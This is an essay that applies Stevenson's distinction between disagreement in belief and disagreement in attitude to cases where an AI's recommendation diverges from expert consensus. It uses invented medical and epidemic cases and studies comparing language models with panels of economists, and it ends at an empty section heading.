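# Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude when an AI departs from expert consensus

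## Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) divided disagreements into two kinds. In a disagreement in belief, two parties hold beliefs that cannot both be true, as when one friend thinks they last met in May and the other is sure it was June. In a disagreement in attitude, the parties have wants, preferences, plans or approvals that cannot all be satisfied. For example, two people may plan to dine out together but dislike each other's choice of restaurant. Stevenson worked in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and how people can support them, and he wanted to know how far science and reasoning can settle arguments about value.

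The distinction has a second use now that people ask AI systems questions they once took only to doctors, judges or analysts. Sometimes an AI's conclusion differs from the expert consensus, meaning the answer most qualified experts give to a question. This is an AI–expert divergence. One side may have the facts wrong. But an expert consensus often rests on judgments about what is worth doing as well as judgments about the facts, and an AI's recommendation may too.

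In an invented case, a scan shows a small nodule in a patient's lung. An AI system that reads the scan and the patient's records recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle to test for cancer. A panel of specialists with the same scan and records would instead wait some months and scan again. Waiting may give a cancer time to spread, but the needle can collapse the lung, and many small nodules are harmless.

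The AI and the panel could disagree in this case for two reasons. The AI may rate cancer as more likely than the panel does, in which case better evidence about the nodule might bring them to agree. Or both may rate it as equally likely, but the AI's recommendations give more weight to a missed cancer than the panel's do. Agreeing on the probability would not resolve that disagreement.

### Stevenson's definitions and examples

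Stevenson drew the distinction in *Ethics and Language* (1944) and again in the 1948 essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", reprinted in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson 1963). According to the essay, two people disagree in belief when one believes something, the other believes its denial or something incompatible with it, and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged. Doctors who differ over the cause of an illness disagree in this way. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours a thing, the other disfavours it or favours it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. An attitude is any psychological disposition to be for or against something, such as love, hate, approval or disapproval.

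Most of Stevenson's examples of disagreement in attitude are everyday ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes several from his 1944 book. One diner wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one, and their disagreement ends when both want to go to the same place. A museum curator wants to buy contemporary pictures, but some of his advisers prefer old masters. John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so injury statistics would not help her persuade him.

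The two kinds of disagreement can occur separately or together. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates this with two medical researchers. If both want to cure a certain disease but differ over whether a proposed treatment would do it, they agree in attitude and disagree in belief. If they agree that each of two treatments may cure a different disease, but there is money to develop only one and they differ over which disease should come first, they agree in belief and disagree in attitude. In the second case, a further trial of either treatment might not resolve their disagreement.

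A dispute among diners shows whether they disagree in belief or in attitude, but an action often leaves this unclear. In Stevenson's example, a chess expert opens weakly against a novice, and an onlooker wonders whether the expert believes the move is strong or, out of charity, does not want to make a strong one. Stevenson asks the reader to vary the expert's desire to win while holding beliefs about the opening constant, then to do the reverse. Either change can alter the move. Belief and attitude are therefore separate causes of what the expert does, even though the onlooker cannot yet tell from one move which of them explains it. Similarly, a doctor who reads an AI's recommendation cannot yet tell whether the AI's beliefs or its attitudes explain it.

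### Why attitudes take the lead in an ethical argument

Most important disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In Stevenson's main example, a union representative argues that a company ought to pay higher wages, and the company's representative replies that the workers ought to get no more than they already do. The two disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, what the company earns, and whether it could raise wages and still make a profit. Stevenson thought that a typical ethical argument contains both kinds of disagreement, and that disagreement in attitude predominates.

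Disagreement in attitude helps determine which beliefs are relevant. Suppose the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union will answer that this is true but irrelevant. Stevenson's explanation is that the fact is unlikely to change anyone's present attitude, whereas news about the cost of living might. Likewise, the nodule's growth rate is relevant to the panel because fast growth would incline them towards a biopsy.

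Stevenson's test of relevance is rather loose, since he counted as a reason any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that this may seem very surprising. The specialists might come to favor a biopsy out of pride after hearing that a rival hospital orders more of them, though that fact has no bearing on this patient. Finding out what a divergence consists of takes a stricter test, which counts only the beliefs that each side's conclusion depends on in a way that side would be prepared to defend.

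Whether the argument is over also depends on attitudes. If the company comes to favour the higher wage, the union will stop arguing about living costs, even if the two still disagree about them. If they agree on every fact raised but still want different wages, neither will feel that the dispute is finished. They may look for more facts, appeal to each other's emotions, go to arbitration, or give up on a peaceful settlement.

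This claim holds for people who have to act, but less well for people who want to know who was right. Suppose the panel changes course and orders the biopsy because the patient is too anxious to wait. The AI and the panel now recommend the same thing but still disagree about how likely cancer is. That settles the matter for the doctor in charge, but not for an engineer checking the accuracy of the AI's estimates.

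Since beliefs can cause attitudes, agreement about facts may produce agreement about values. For example, a child who comes to believe that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it. But Stevenson denied that this must always happen. He argued that two people could share all their beliefs, commit no logical error, overlook no evidence and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social position. He declined to guess how often such differences occur. He called the assumption that shared beliefs always lead to shared attitudes a useful maxim, because it prompts people to look for differences in their beliefs, but said that it had no proper foundation in present knowledge. Yale refused him tenure, apparently because he had concluded in *Ethics and Language* that reason may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes.

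### Disagreement about attitudes

People can disagree about attitudes without disagreeing in attitude. In Stevenson's example, one man believes that most voters will favour a proposed tax and another believes that they will not. The two men disagree in belief, and a vote would show which of them was right, but their own attitudes to the tax may be identical.

A disagreement about what patients prefer is a disagreement in belief, though it can look like a difference over values, especially in medicine, where preferences are so often the topic. Suppose the AI argues for the biopsy partly because it thinks most patients in this position would rather know at once, while the panel thinks most would rather avoid the needle. A survey of patients could settle this. The AI and the panel may even share the relevant attitude, that the patient's own preference should count heavily.

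The same confusion can make an AI seem to agree with experts when it does not. A system that accurately predicts what the panel would recommend has a correct belief, or something like one, about the panel's attitudes, but its own recommendation might still differ.

### Disagreeing without arguing

Stevenson's definitions, taken literally, are hard to apply to the biopsy case. They require that neither party be content to leave the other's belief or attitude unchanged. But the AI may have no tendency to press its view on the specialists, and the specialists may never have seen its output. If a hospital discovered the divergence only months later, in an audit, it is unclear whether the AI and the specialists had disagreed.

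Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, in *Relativism and Monadic Truth* (2009), distinguish disagreement as an activity, which two people carry on by arguing, from disagreement as a state, which two people are in because of what they think. Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls this the difference between having a disagreement and being in disagreement, and remarks that he may be in disagreement with Plato about government although they can never talk. MacFarlane (2012), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, gives the example of the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians, who were in disagreement over whether to burn or bury the dead before either people had heard of the other.

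Two people can also argue while agreeing on everything at issue, because they misunderstand each other or because one of them is playing devil's advocate. Similarly, an AI instructed to attack whatever a panel of experts proposes will produce arguments against the panel whether or not it disagrees with them.

MacFarlane thinks being in disagreement is more basic than having a disagreement, since having one involves taking oneself to be in one. His earlier paper *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006) gives an example close to the biopsy case. Two research groups, unknown to each other, study the same epidemic using different bodies of evidence. One concludes that it probably spread to humans from birds, and the other that birds are an unlikely source and spores in the soil a better one. Someone who reads both reports can see that the groups disagree, and the groups will accept that description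 when they meet.

The corresponding account for attitudes requires only that they conflict, not that anyone has a motive to change them. Ridge (2013), in *Disagreement*, contrasts Stevenson's own account with a "Stevensonian" one, on which two people disagree if, roughly, their beliefs cannot be true together or their attitudes cannot be satisfied together. Stevenson had summed up his distinction in nearly those terms. The Stanford entry suggests that he accepted the broader notion all along and focused on the activity of disagreeing because he was interested in how people deal with moral problems. He certainly recognised that some people differ in attitude but never make an issue of it because they are too timid, aloof or short of time.

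Whether two people's attitudes can both be satisfied depends on who holds them as well as on their content. In MacFarlane's illustration, Alvin and Melvin have the same desire, to eat a particular cupcake, but only one of them can get what he wants. Meg wants only the frosting and Peg wants only the cake, so one cupcake can satisfy both even though their desires differ. The AI and the panel are in conflict because their recommendations concern one patient, who cannot both have the biopsy now and go without it.

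Ridge came to think that joint satisfaction is too generous a test of disagreement. His book *Impassioned Belief* (2014) raises four worries about it, which a reading-group post, *Chapter 6* (2014), sets out. Two people who want different football teams to win have attitudes that cannot both be satisfied, yet they seem merely to differ, not to disagree. The same goes for a dog that wants a walk and an owner who wants a quiet evening. Fantasies and suppositions can also have incompatible contents, but nobody speaks of disagreement in fantasy. The fourth worry concerns advice. If two people disagree about what a third should do, and each one's view amounts to a preference about what to do in that person's place, both preferences could be satisfied.

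Allan Gibbard had answered the fourth worry by treating such judgments as plans for being in the other person's situation. Brutus can plot to bring Caesar to the Senate and still judge that the thing to do in Caesar's position is to stay away. Ridge instead proposes "disagreement in prescription", in which people disagree when they would give incompatible advice if they were advising with complete honesty and candour. This fits the biopsy case because the AI and the panel both give advice. A commenter on the post objected that this reverses the explanation, since people presumably give conflicting advice because they disagree. Even if that is right, conflicting advice is still good evidence of an underlying disagreement.

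Another objection in the same discussion, which the commenter credits to the philosopher Jamie Dreier, matters more in practice. Suppose one adviser thinks a person must do something and another thinks the person may refrain. They disagree, but the permissive adviser gives no contrary advice. If the specialists regarded the biopsy as optional, ordering it would not contradict anything they had said, and neither joint satisfaction nor conflicting advice would easily distinguish "optional" from "required". Ridge replied that he was torn between two repairs. One is to say that a plan to act is incompatible with a plan to act or not as one pleases. The other is to say that the conflict lies in the beliefs the two judgments involve. In the invented case the specialists prefer to wait, so the conflict is plain. A real guideline that leaves a test to the doctor's discretion would need more care.

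### The distinction without emotivism

Stevenson was an emotivist, meaning he held that moral language serves mainly to express attitudes and influence other people's, as exclamations and commands do, and only secondarily to describe. He compared the difference between earlier theories and his own to that between "describing a desert and irrigating it". He thought moral judgments often convey beliefs as well, so he did not consider "good" purely emotive, like "hurrah".

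Oya (2019), in *Classical Emotivism*, distinguishes emotivism from subjectivism, on which "telling lies is wrong" means "I disapprove of telling lies". Subjectivists hold that the sentence reports an attitude, and that the report may be false, while emotivists hold that it expresses the attitude. Stevenson's case of the voters and the tax bears on this dispute. He thought subjectivists treated moral disagreement as disagreement in belief about attitudes, and so left out the conflict between the attitudes themselves.

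Stevenson's distinction can be used without accepting emotivism. On any theory of what "ought" means, the union wants higher wages and the company does not. Emotivism adds the thesis that moral disagreement consists essentially in such a clash of attitudes, which many philosophers reject. On one conception described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it, have beliefs that cannot both be true, just as if they were disputing the age of the Earth. Someone who holds that view can still observe that Jane and Eric also want different things. MacFarlane, a relativist about truth rather than an emotivist, counts the clash of attitudes as one genuine kind of disagreement among several.

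A reader who holds that "this patient ought to have a biopsy" is true or false can still ask how likely the AI and the panel each think cancer is, and how much weight each gives to missing a cancer. But the reader would need an argument before accepting Stevenson's claim that the dispute ends when attitudes agree. If there is a truth about what the patient ought to have, the AI and the panel could agree on the wrong recommendation.

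### Beliefs and attitudes in a machine

Applying this distinction to an AI seems to presuppose that it has beliefs and attitudes, but Stevenson's account of these states makes this a weaker assumption than it looks. He treated both as dispositions that differ in their causes and effects. An attitude, for example, is a disposition to help or hinder its object. He rejected the "antiquated school of thought" (quoted in the older Stanford entry) that saw beliefs as mental photographs and attitudes as the drives of a separate faculty.

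Stevenson wrote about people, not machines, but the chess test also applies to an AI. A tester can show the AI a scan with a slower-growing nodule and see whether its estimate of cancer falls and its recommendation changes. The tester can then keep the scan the same and tell the AI that the patient's other lung is badly damaged, so a collapse would be far more dangerous. If the estimate stays the same but the recommendation changes, something in the system plays the role that an attitude plays in a person. We can conclude this without deciding whether the system is conscious.

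Several philosophers separate the questions in a similar way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models separately from ascribing phenomenal consciousness (felt experience), for which it recommends greater caution. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to discuss how a system behaves without claiming that it has beliefs and desires in the full human sense. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, address the harder question of whether models have real beliefs, desires and intentions by examining the models' internal representations and dispositions to act.

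The dispositional approach works only if the AI has the relevant dispositions. If rewording the question reverses the AI's recommendation, it may have no settled attitude for the panel to disagree with. Examining the system's internals may not settle whether it has one. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching a model's internal features to beliefs or desires are still too fragile, and that such claims need grounding in behaviour.

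### Three distinctions that people run together

The contrast between belief and attitude concerns the states the parties are in. Two other contrasts sound similar but do not always coincide with it.

Whether a question is factual or evaluative depends on what it is about. People can have beliefs about evaluative questions. Jane's belief about eating meat is an example, if moral judgments are beliefs. People can also have attitudes toward factual matters, as when the patient hopes that the nodule is harmless, which is something laboratory tests address. Someone who calls the biopsy case "a disagreement about values" could therefore mean either that the question is evaluative or that the parties want different things.

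Calling a disagreement an error, rather than a difference in values, implies that someone has gone wrong. When two beliefs cannot both be true, at least one is false, but the person who holds the false one may have reasoned correctly from poor evidence. The link between disagreement and error is weaker still when the beliefs are about probabilities. In another of MacFarlane's examples, two weather reporters put the chance of rain at 0.7 and 0.8. Neither could adopt the other's view without a change of mind, so they disagree in a sense, but tomorrow's weather will not prove either of them wrong. The AI and the panel may differ about cancer in the same way, in which case a positive biopsy would not by itself show that the panel made a mistake.

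Differences in attitude can rest on factual errors. The specialists might dread the needle because they remember complication rates from an older technique. If they learn the current rates, their dread may fade. Philosophers dispute whether an attitude that rests on no false belief can itself be a mistake. So neither the AI's departure from the panel nor the claim that it merely has different values settles whether the AI is mistaken.

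## Checking that the AI and the experts disagree about the same thing

Before asking whether an AI and the experts disagree in belief or attitude, it helps to check that they answered the same question. In the biopsy case, the hospital might discover that a technician had asked the AI which test would best establish whether the nodule was cancer, while the panel had considered what to do next for the patient. A biopsy could be the best test and waiting could still be the best next step, so their different answers would not amount to a disagreement.

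The AI and the panel may also have worked from different evidence. Perhaps the AI had an older scan, which the panel never saw, showing that the nodule had grown. The two would still disagree, like MacFarlane's research groups who studied the same epidemic using different data. But the hospital should show the panel the old scan before concluding anything about how either side reasons or what it values.

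Researchers can run into the same problem when comparing a model with experts. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 23 education experts and concluded that the model takes firm positions on matters that divide the experts, such as emotional support for learners. The experts had rated the importance of 48 principles on a nine-point scale. In a later round, 17 of them considered whether an AI should support a stressed learner directly or recognise the stress and refer the learner to a person. One preferred direct support, eight preferred referral, and eight thought both important, depending on context.

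GPT-5.1 had a different task. It read two short classroom scenarios at a time and had to reply "A" or "B", so it could not answer that the choice depends on context. Scenarios about emotional matters won 60% of their comparisons, more than those on any other topic. But many of those wins came against scenarios on unrelated topics, and the win rate does not show that the model would comfort a learner instead of calling a teacher. The model may well differ from the eight experts who preferred referral, but testing that would require asking it the same question they answered, with the same three options.

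### Merely verbal disputes

Two sides may have the same question and evidence but use a key word differently. The American philosopher William James described a group arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk. He does if "go round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Nobody in the group disputed where the man or the squirrel had been.

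Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. This can happen even when both intend the word in its ordinary sense, if one of them is wrong about what that sense is. Such a dispute is just as pointless as one in which they mean different things by the word, unless something else, such as a criminal charge, depends on the word.

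People often cannot define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that does not require definitions. The parties stop using the word they may understand differently. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still dispute and that is part of the original argument. Roughly, a sentence is part of the argument if reasonable parties who agreed on it would also agree on the original question. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not merely verbal, and they now have something clearer to argue about. Otherwise, it probably was merely verbal.

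Two people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree over whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, but a dispute over whether Pluto is a planet may disappear once people stop using the word "planet".

Suppose the AI's report calls the nodule "suspicious" and the panel's report does not. The hospital can ask both sides, without using that word, how likely cancer is and what should happen next. If both put the chance at 8% and would scan again in three months, they differ only in how likely cancer must be before they call a nodule "suspicious". If the AI puts the chance at 30% and the panel at 8%, they disagree in belief. The original dispute over the biopsy remains without the word, because neither side needs it to state their position.

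The result applies only to the parties who took the test. A panel at a second hospital might mean the same thing by "suspicious" as the AI does and still reject the AI's report because the panel thinks cancer is less likely.

The same test can expose false agreement. Chalmers points out that people sometimes accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. The AI and the panel might both label a nodule "low risk" when the AI uses the label for a 1% chance of cancer and the panel uses it for a 10% chance. An audit that compared only the labels would count this as agreement.

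The test has a known exception. Chalmers considers two philosophers who agree on every non-moral fact about an action but disagree over whether it is right. If they ban "right", they will use "ought" instead, and once they have banned every moral word they can no longer state their disagreement. He does not infer that the dispute was verbal, because it rests on a concept too basic to put in other terms. Likewise, if the AI and the panel agree on every probability and outcome but not on what the patient ought to have, their dispute need not be verbal just because they cannot restate it without "ought".

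Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. A hospital that did so wrongly might leave a cancer untreated. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who claims that a philosophical debate is merely verbal, because philosophers usually state their positions with care. The burden seems lighter for a dispute between an AI and an expert panel that have never communicated, since neither has had a chance to explain its terms to the other.

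### What goes into an expert consensus

An AI can depart from an expert consensus without contradicting anything the experts know as experts. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?* (2022), argues that positions people take for expert opinion often contain values from outside the experts' field. She wrote in April 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown on the advice of epidemiologists. They knew how the virus spread, but they were not experts on what isolation does to people who live alone, the economic damage, or how to weigh such harms against infections. Fileva says that even if every epidemiologist had favoured the lockdown, their agreement would not have been an expert opinion that it was best all things considered.

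Fileva accepts that experts rely on values. Some values are intrinsic to a field, meaning that every expert in it ought to hold them as an expert. A physicist, for example, ought to prefer a clumsy theory to a beautiful one if the clumsy one has better evidence. Members of a literary prize committee may weigh originality against flawless execution differently, and each can still be giving an expert opinion. Other values come from outside the field, and a whole profession may share them. Psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and Fileva says this verdict was clearly not just medical.

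Her medical example is close to the biopsy case. Ana has cancer, and her oncologist recommends chemotherapy that would cut the chance of recurrence by 10 percent. It would also cause nausea, anaemia and hair loss and keep her off work for several months. Sam, who is 75, retired and already bald, might reasonably accept the treatment that Ana refuses. Oncologists know the risks and benefits, but how much each should count depends on what Ana values, even if they all recommend the treatment.

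Fileva also cites a study by the economist Victor Fuchs, which found that economists broadly agreed on factual questions but split almost evenly on value-laden ones. If other fields are similar, much apparent disagreement among experts falls outside their expertise, though a study of one discipline is weak evidence that the pattern is general.

She advises laypeople to separate the descriptive part of an expert's position from the normative part and to press experts to keep to the first. Experts whose opinions include a value judgment should say so. The hospital could therefore ask the panel how likely cancer is and how often the needle collapses a lung, and ask separately why the panel favours waiting given those figures. If the AI accepts the figures and disagrees only with how the panel weighs them, it has not contradicted the panel's medical knowledge. Its own weighing may still be wrong,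 since the AI has no special authority over the patient's values either.

Fileva allows for exceptions. If a painless injection without side effects would save a man's life, only one ranking of the outcomes is reasonable, and it hardly matters that the ranking is not medical. A patient who cannot absorb the relevant information may also do better to follow a well-informed doctor, even when the advice depends partly on values from outside medicine. Her line between values inside and outside a field is harder to draw in medicine than in physics. Oncologists, for example, may disagree over whether they should, as oncologists, put survival ahead of comfort.

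### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets regularly asks panels of leading academic economists whether they agree with short propositions about policy and markets. For *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 propositions, dating from November 2011 to January 2026. They put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it for one of five answers, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", a one- or two-sentence reason, and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

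The models gave the economists' most common answer, an exact match, between 45.2% and 64.6% of the time, depending on the model. For five of the models, the table shows the share of answers within one step of the most common vote and the match rate when Gürdal and Torul scored the models' stated reasons instead of their votes.

| | Exact match, votes (%) | Within one step, votes (%) | Exact match, stated reasons (%) |
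|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6 | 95.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6 | 96.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 96.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6 | 85.1 | 32.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2 | 78.0 | 28.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from the experts' most common vote on about 41% of propositions, but it was two or more steps away on only about 3% (as "Agree" is from "Disagree"). Most of its misses were therefore differences of degree or of willingness to commit. Grok 4.1 was two or more steps away on 22%, which is much harder to explain as differences in emphasis.

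### Divergences that come from the answer format

The most striking difference was that the economists chose "Strongly Agree" in 13.1% of cases and the models in 0.1%. The gap is real, but it overstates how far the models diverge from the consensus, because it compares one model's single answers with the spread of many people's votes. Suppose that on every proposition half the economists agree and a third strongly agree. A model that always answered "Agree" would match the most common vote every time, but it would look more cautious than the consensus because it never chose "Strongly Agree".

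The percentages also have different bases, because 17.9% of the economists' responses were "no opinion" or abstentions, an option the models did not have. Without those responses, the economists' share for "Strongly Agree" rises to about 16% and their share for "Agree" rises from 33.3% to about 41%. The models' 59.9% for "Agree" is nearly double the original figure and still well above the adjusted one.

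Some of the models' caution may come from the rating scale. Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, point out that models asked directly for a rating tend to give typical answers and vary far less than people do. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in models, adds free-text answers to its agree-or-disagree questions, partly because such scales can encourage acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement presented. Acquiescence cannot fully explain the answers on economics, since Grok 4.1 disagreed or strongly disagreed about half the time.

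Gürdal and Torul tried to overcome the limits of the answer scale by scoring the models' reasons. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each of the five answers to every proposition, then converted the text into vectors to measure how closely a model's own reason resembled each sample. Each answer received a weight proportional to exp(*s*/0.01), where *s* is the similarity. The average weight was 22.3% for "Strongly Agree" and 13.9% for "Strongly Disagree", an answer chosen in only 3.1% of the economists' responses. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning expresses strong convictions that don't show in their votes, most plausibly because training has taught them to sound neutral.

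That conclusion needs more support. With that formula, an advantage of 0.03 in similarity multiplies an answer's weight by about 20, so small differences in wording can produce an extreme score. Gürdal and Torul do report that moderate changes to the 0.01 setting did not affect their main findings. But they compared the models' scored reasons with the economists' votes, without scoring the economists' reasons in the same way, and short justifications by economists might look just as extreme. They also acknowledge that the model that wrote the samples was one of the 15 tested.

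The models seem to side with different economists depending on whether we compare their votes or their reasons. Most models voted slightly more often with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who are associated with free-market views, than with those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But the reasons given by 14 of the 15 models were closer to those of a simulated Daron Acemoglu of MIT than to those of a simulated John Cochrane of Hoover, on the propositions that most divided the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated both men, so the second result depends on how well it imitated them.

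### What matching the most common vote shows

The economists matched their panel's most common vote only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better. So a model that departs from that vote is doing what panel members do nearly half the time. A model could also match the vote by having learned what economists tend to say.

The models matched less well where the economists were divided. They also did worse on recent propositions, but once Gürdal and Torul controlled for how divided and uncertain the economists were, the effect of a proposition's year shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant. Gürdal and Torul take this to show that models depend on a clear consensus in their training data. However, part of the decline where economists were divided comes from the measure itself. If 40% of a panel chooses "Agree" and the rest scatter across other answers, 60% of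 the panel doesn't match the most common vote either. On the third of propositions that divided economists most, two economists gave the same answer only 31.2% of the time, against 46.5% on the most settled third.

A study that used a different benchmark suggests that the choice of measure does not explain all of the disagreement. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. On questions where pro-market and pro-intervention views predict different results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring, closed-source models were right 60.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% on other questions. Most models also did better when the published result matched the pro-intervention prediction. These are errors about published findings, so a model's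 political lean can show up in answers that look purely factual.

Published findings can be wrong too, but we can at least test the experts against them. In *EconCausal* (2025), which introduced the benchmark that Lee and colleagues extended, three economists answered ten questions on each task. On one task they scored 23.3%, while closed-source models scored 50.3%. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that agreeing with economists is not always the same as agreeing with the published evidence.

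Value judgments are another reason for mismatches. Gürdal and Torul sorted the propositions by keyword into 134 about what should be done and 751 about what is the case. Every model matched the experts less often on the first group, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. This would be expected if votes on policy combine forecasts with values, as Fileva's argument implies. The keyword sort is crude, though, because a vote on whether a policy's benefits exceed its costs may depend on whose losses the voter counts, even if the proposition doesn't contain the word "should".

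The models and the economists did not always have the same evidence either. The prompt gave no date, so a model answering a question from 2012 may have had information about how things turned out. On newer propositions, the economists had information that the model could not have had. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made noticeably larger errors on propositions published just after its training data ended, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku showed no detectable jump in errors.

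The confidence ratings are hard to interpret because Gürdal and Torul asked each model how confident it was in its answer, then checked whether most economists gave the same one. Grok 4.1 gave itself an average of 8.4 out of 10 while matching the economists least, which Gürdal and Torul call severe miscalibration. But an economist who was sure of a minority view would fail that test too. The economists who reported the highest confidence matched the majority less often than those who reported moderate confidence.

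Consulting more models is a weak check. On average, two of the 15 models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists, and models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. If a second model also departs from the panel, it may just have the same tendencies as the first.

All but two of the models behind these figures answered without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying. The two exceptions, DeepSeek models that reason by default, matched less often than most of the others, at 56.0% and 51.6%. Two models from one company are too few to establish what reasoning does in general, and Gürdal and Torul say that their results might change with it switched on. They also used a single prompt, so their data can't show how many answers would stay the same if it were reworded.

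Counting votes also discards information about the experts. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, object to majority voting in AI development because it removes minority views, sometimes those of the people who know most about the question. They recommend that people exchange their reasons as well as their judgments. Two economists might both vote "Disagree" on raising the minimum wage, one because she expects it to cost jobs and the other because he would rather help poor families through the tax system. If a model also answers "Disagree", its vote matches both of theirs but does not show which of them, if either, it agrees with about jobs.

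## Writing out the empirical and value premises on each side

If those two economists and the model each wrote down the steps that led to their vote, a reader could check which economist the model resembled. This method, called decomposition, splits a dispute into differences over empirical premises (claims about how things are, were or will be) and differences over value premises (claims about what is good, bad, required or worth more than something else).

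An analyst writes out each side's conclusion and the premises that lead to it, including any unstated premises the argument depends on. The analyst then labels each premise as empirical or value, compares the two lists, and looks for the root disagreements, which are the differences that would remain if the two sides settled all the others.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts premises into five types. Factual premises are claims about what is or has been the case, and forecasts are claims about what will be. Causal premises are claims that one thing produces, changes or prevents another. Definitional premises specify what a term covers, and evaluative premises are claims that an action or outcome is good or bad. The first three types are empirical premises, and evaluative premises are value premises. Definitional premises are neither, but they can cause differences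 in both.

### Closing schools in an epidemic

In an invented case, a respiratory epidemic is spreading through a city. A public-health panel recommends closing the schools for four weeks, and an AI system with the same data recommends keeping them open. According to the panel's report, the hospitals have 200 free beds, and if schools stay open, 300 patients will need one at the peak, so 100 will go without. If the schools close, everyone who needs a bed will get one.

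The AI accepts the first two figures. But it estimates that 80 patients would still go without a bed if the schools closed, because children would mix elsewhere and some nurses would have to stay home with their own children. It adds that the poorest pupils would never fully make up the lessons they missed.

None of this settles what the city should do. Someone could believe every figure in the panel's report and still want the schools open, so the panel must also assume that finding beds for 100 patients is worth the lost lessons. The AI must assume that finding beds for 20 is not worth lasting harm to the poorest pupils. The report doesn't mention learning, but when the analyst asks, the panel says it expects pupils to catch up within a year. The analyst also finds that the panel meant to keep schools open for the children of hospital staff, which the AI had not realised.

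| Premise | Type | Panel | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hospital beds now | Factual | 200 | 200 |
| Patients needing a bed at the peak if schools stay open | Forecast | 300 | 300 |
| Patients without a bed if schools close | Causal | None | 80 |
| Effect of closing on the poorest pupils | Causal | They catch up within a year (unstated) | They never fully catch up |
| Who stays at home when schools "close" | Definitional | Everyone except the children of hospital staff (unstated) | Every pupil (unstated) |
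| Whether the extra beds are worth the lost lessons | Evaluative | Yes (unstated) | No (unstated) |

The definition is the easiest difference to settle. When the analyst tells the AI that nurses' children could still go to school, it lowers its estimate from 80 patients without a bed to 70, so the definition accounted for a small part of the causal difference. The rest comes from the AI expecting more mixing among children outside school than the panel expects. That is a root disagreement, and studies of earlier closures might narrow it.

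The "yes" and "no" in the last row are judgments about different tradeoffs. The panel is weighing 100 patients against lessons that pupils soon make up, while the AI is weighing 30 patients against a lasting loss. To compare their values, the analyst has to ask each side what it would recommend if the other's figures were right.

Suppose the AI recommends keeping the schools open on its own figures but closing them on the panel's, while the panel recommends closing them on either set. The two then have different values, since they disagree even when both use the AI's figures. But this difference affects the recommendation only if the AI's figures are roughly right. If new studies supported the panel's figures, both would recommend closing the schools, and the city might never learn that they weigh schooling differently.

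The analyst can also change one figure at a time and see whether the AI's recommendation changes. It might change with the number of patients but not with the figure for learning. Then a study of how much children mix outside school could change the recommendation, but a study of how well pupils catch up could not, even though the two sides disagree on both causal questions.

Some disputes have no root disagreement. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe experiments in which two people with different rules for judging the same clues worked through a series of problems together. Their rules grew more alike, but they kept disagreeing because they applied their new rules less consistently. This inconsistency caused more of the conflict than the differences between their rules. Asking the AI the school question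 several times, in different words, would help an analyst avoid mistaking a chance reversal for a difference in values.

### The Denver police bullets

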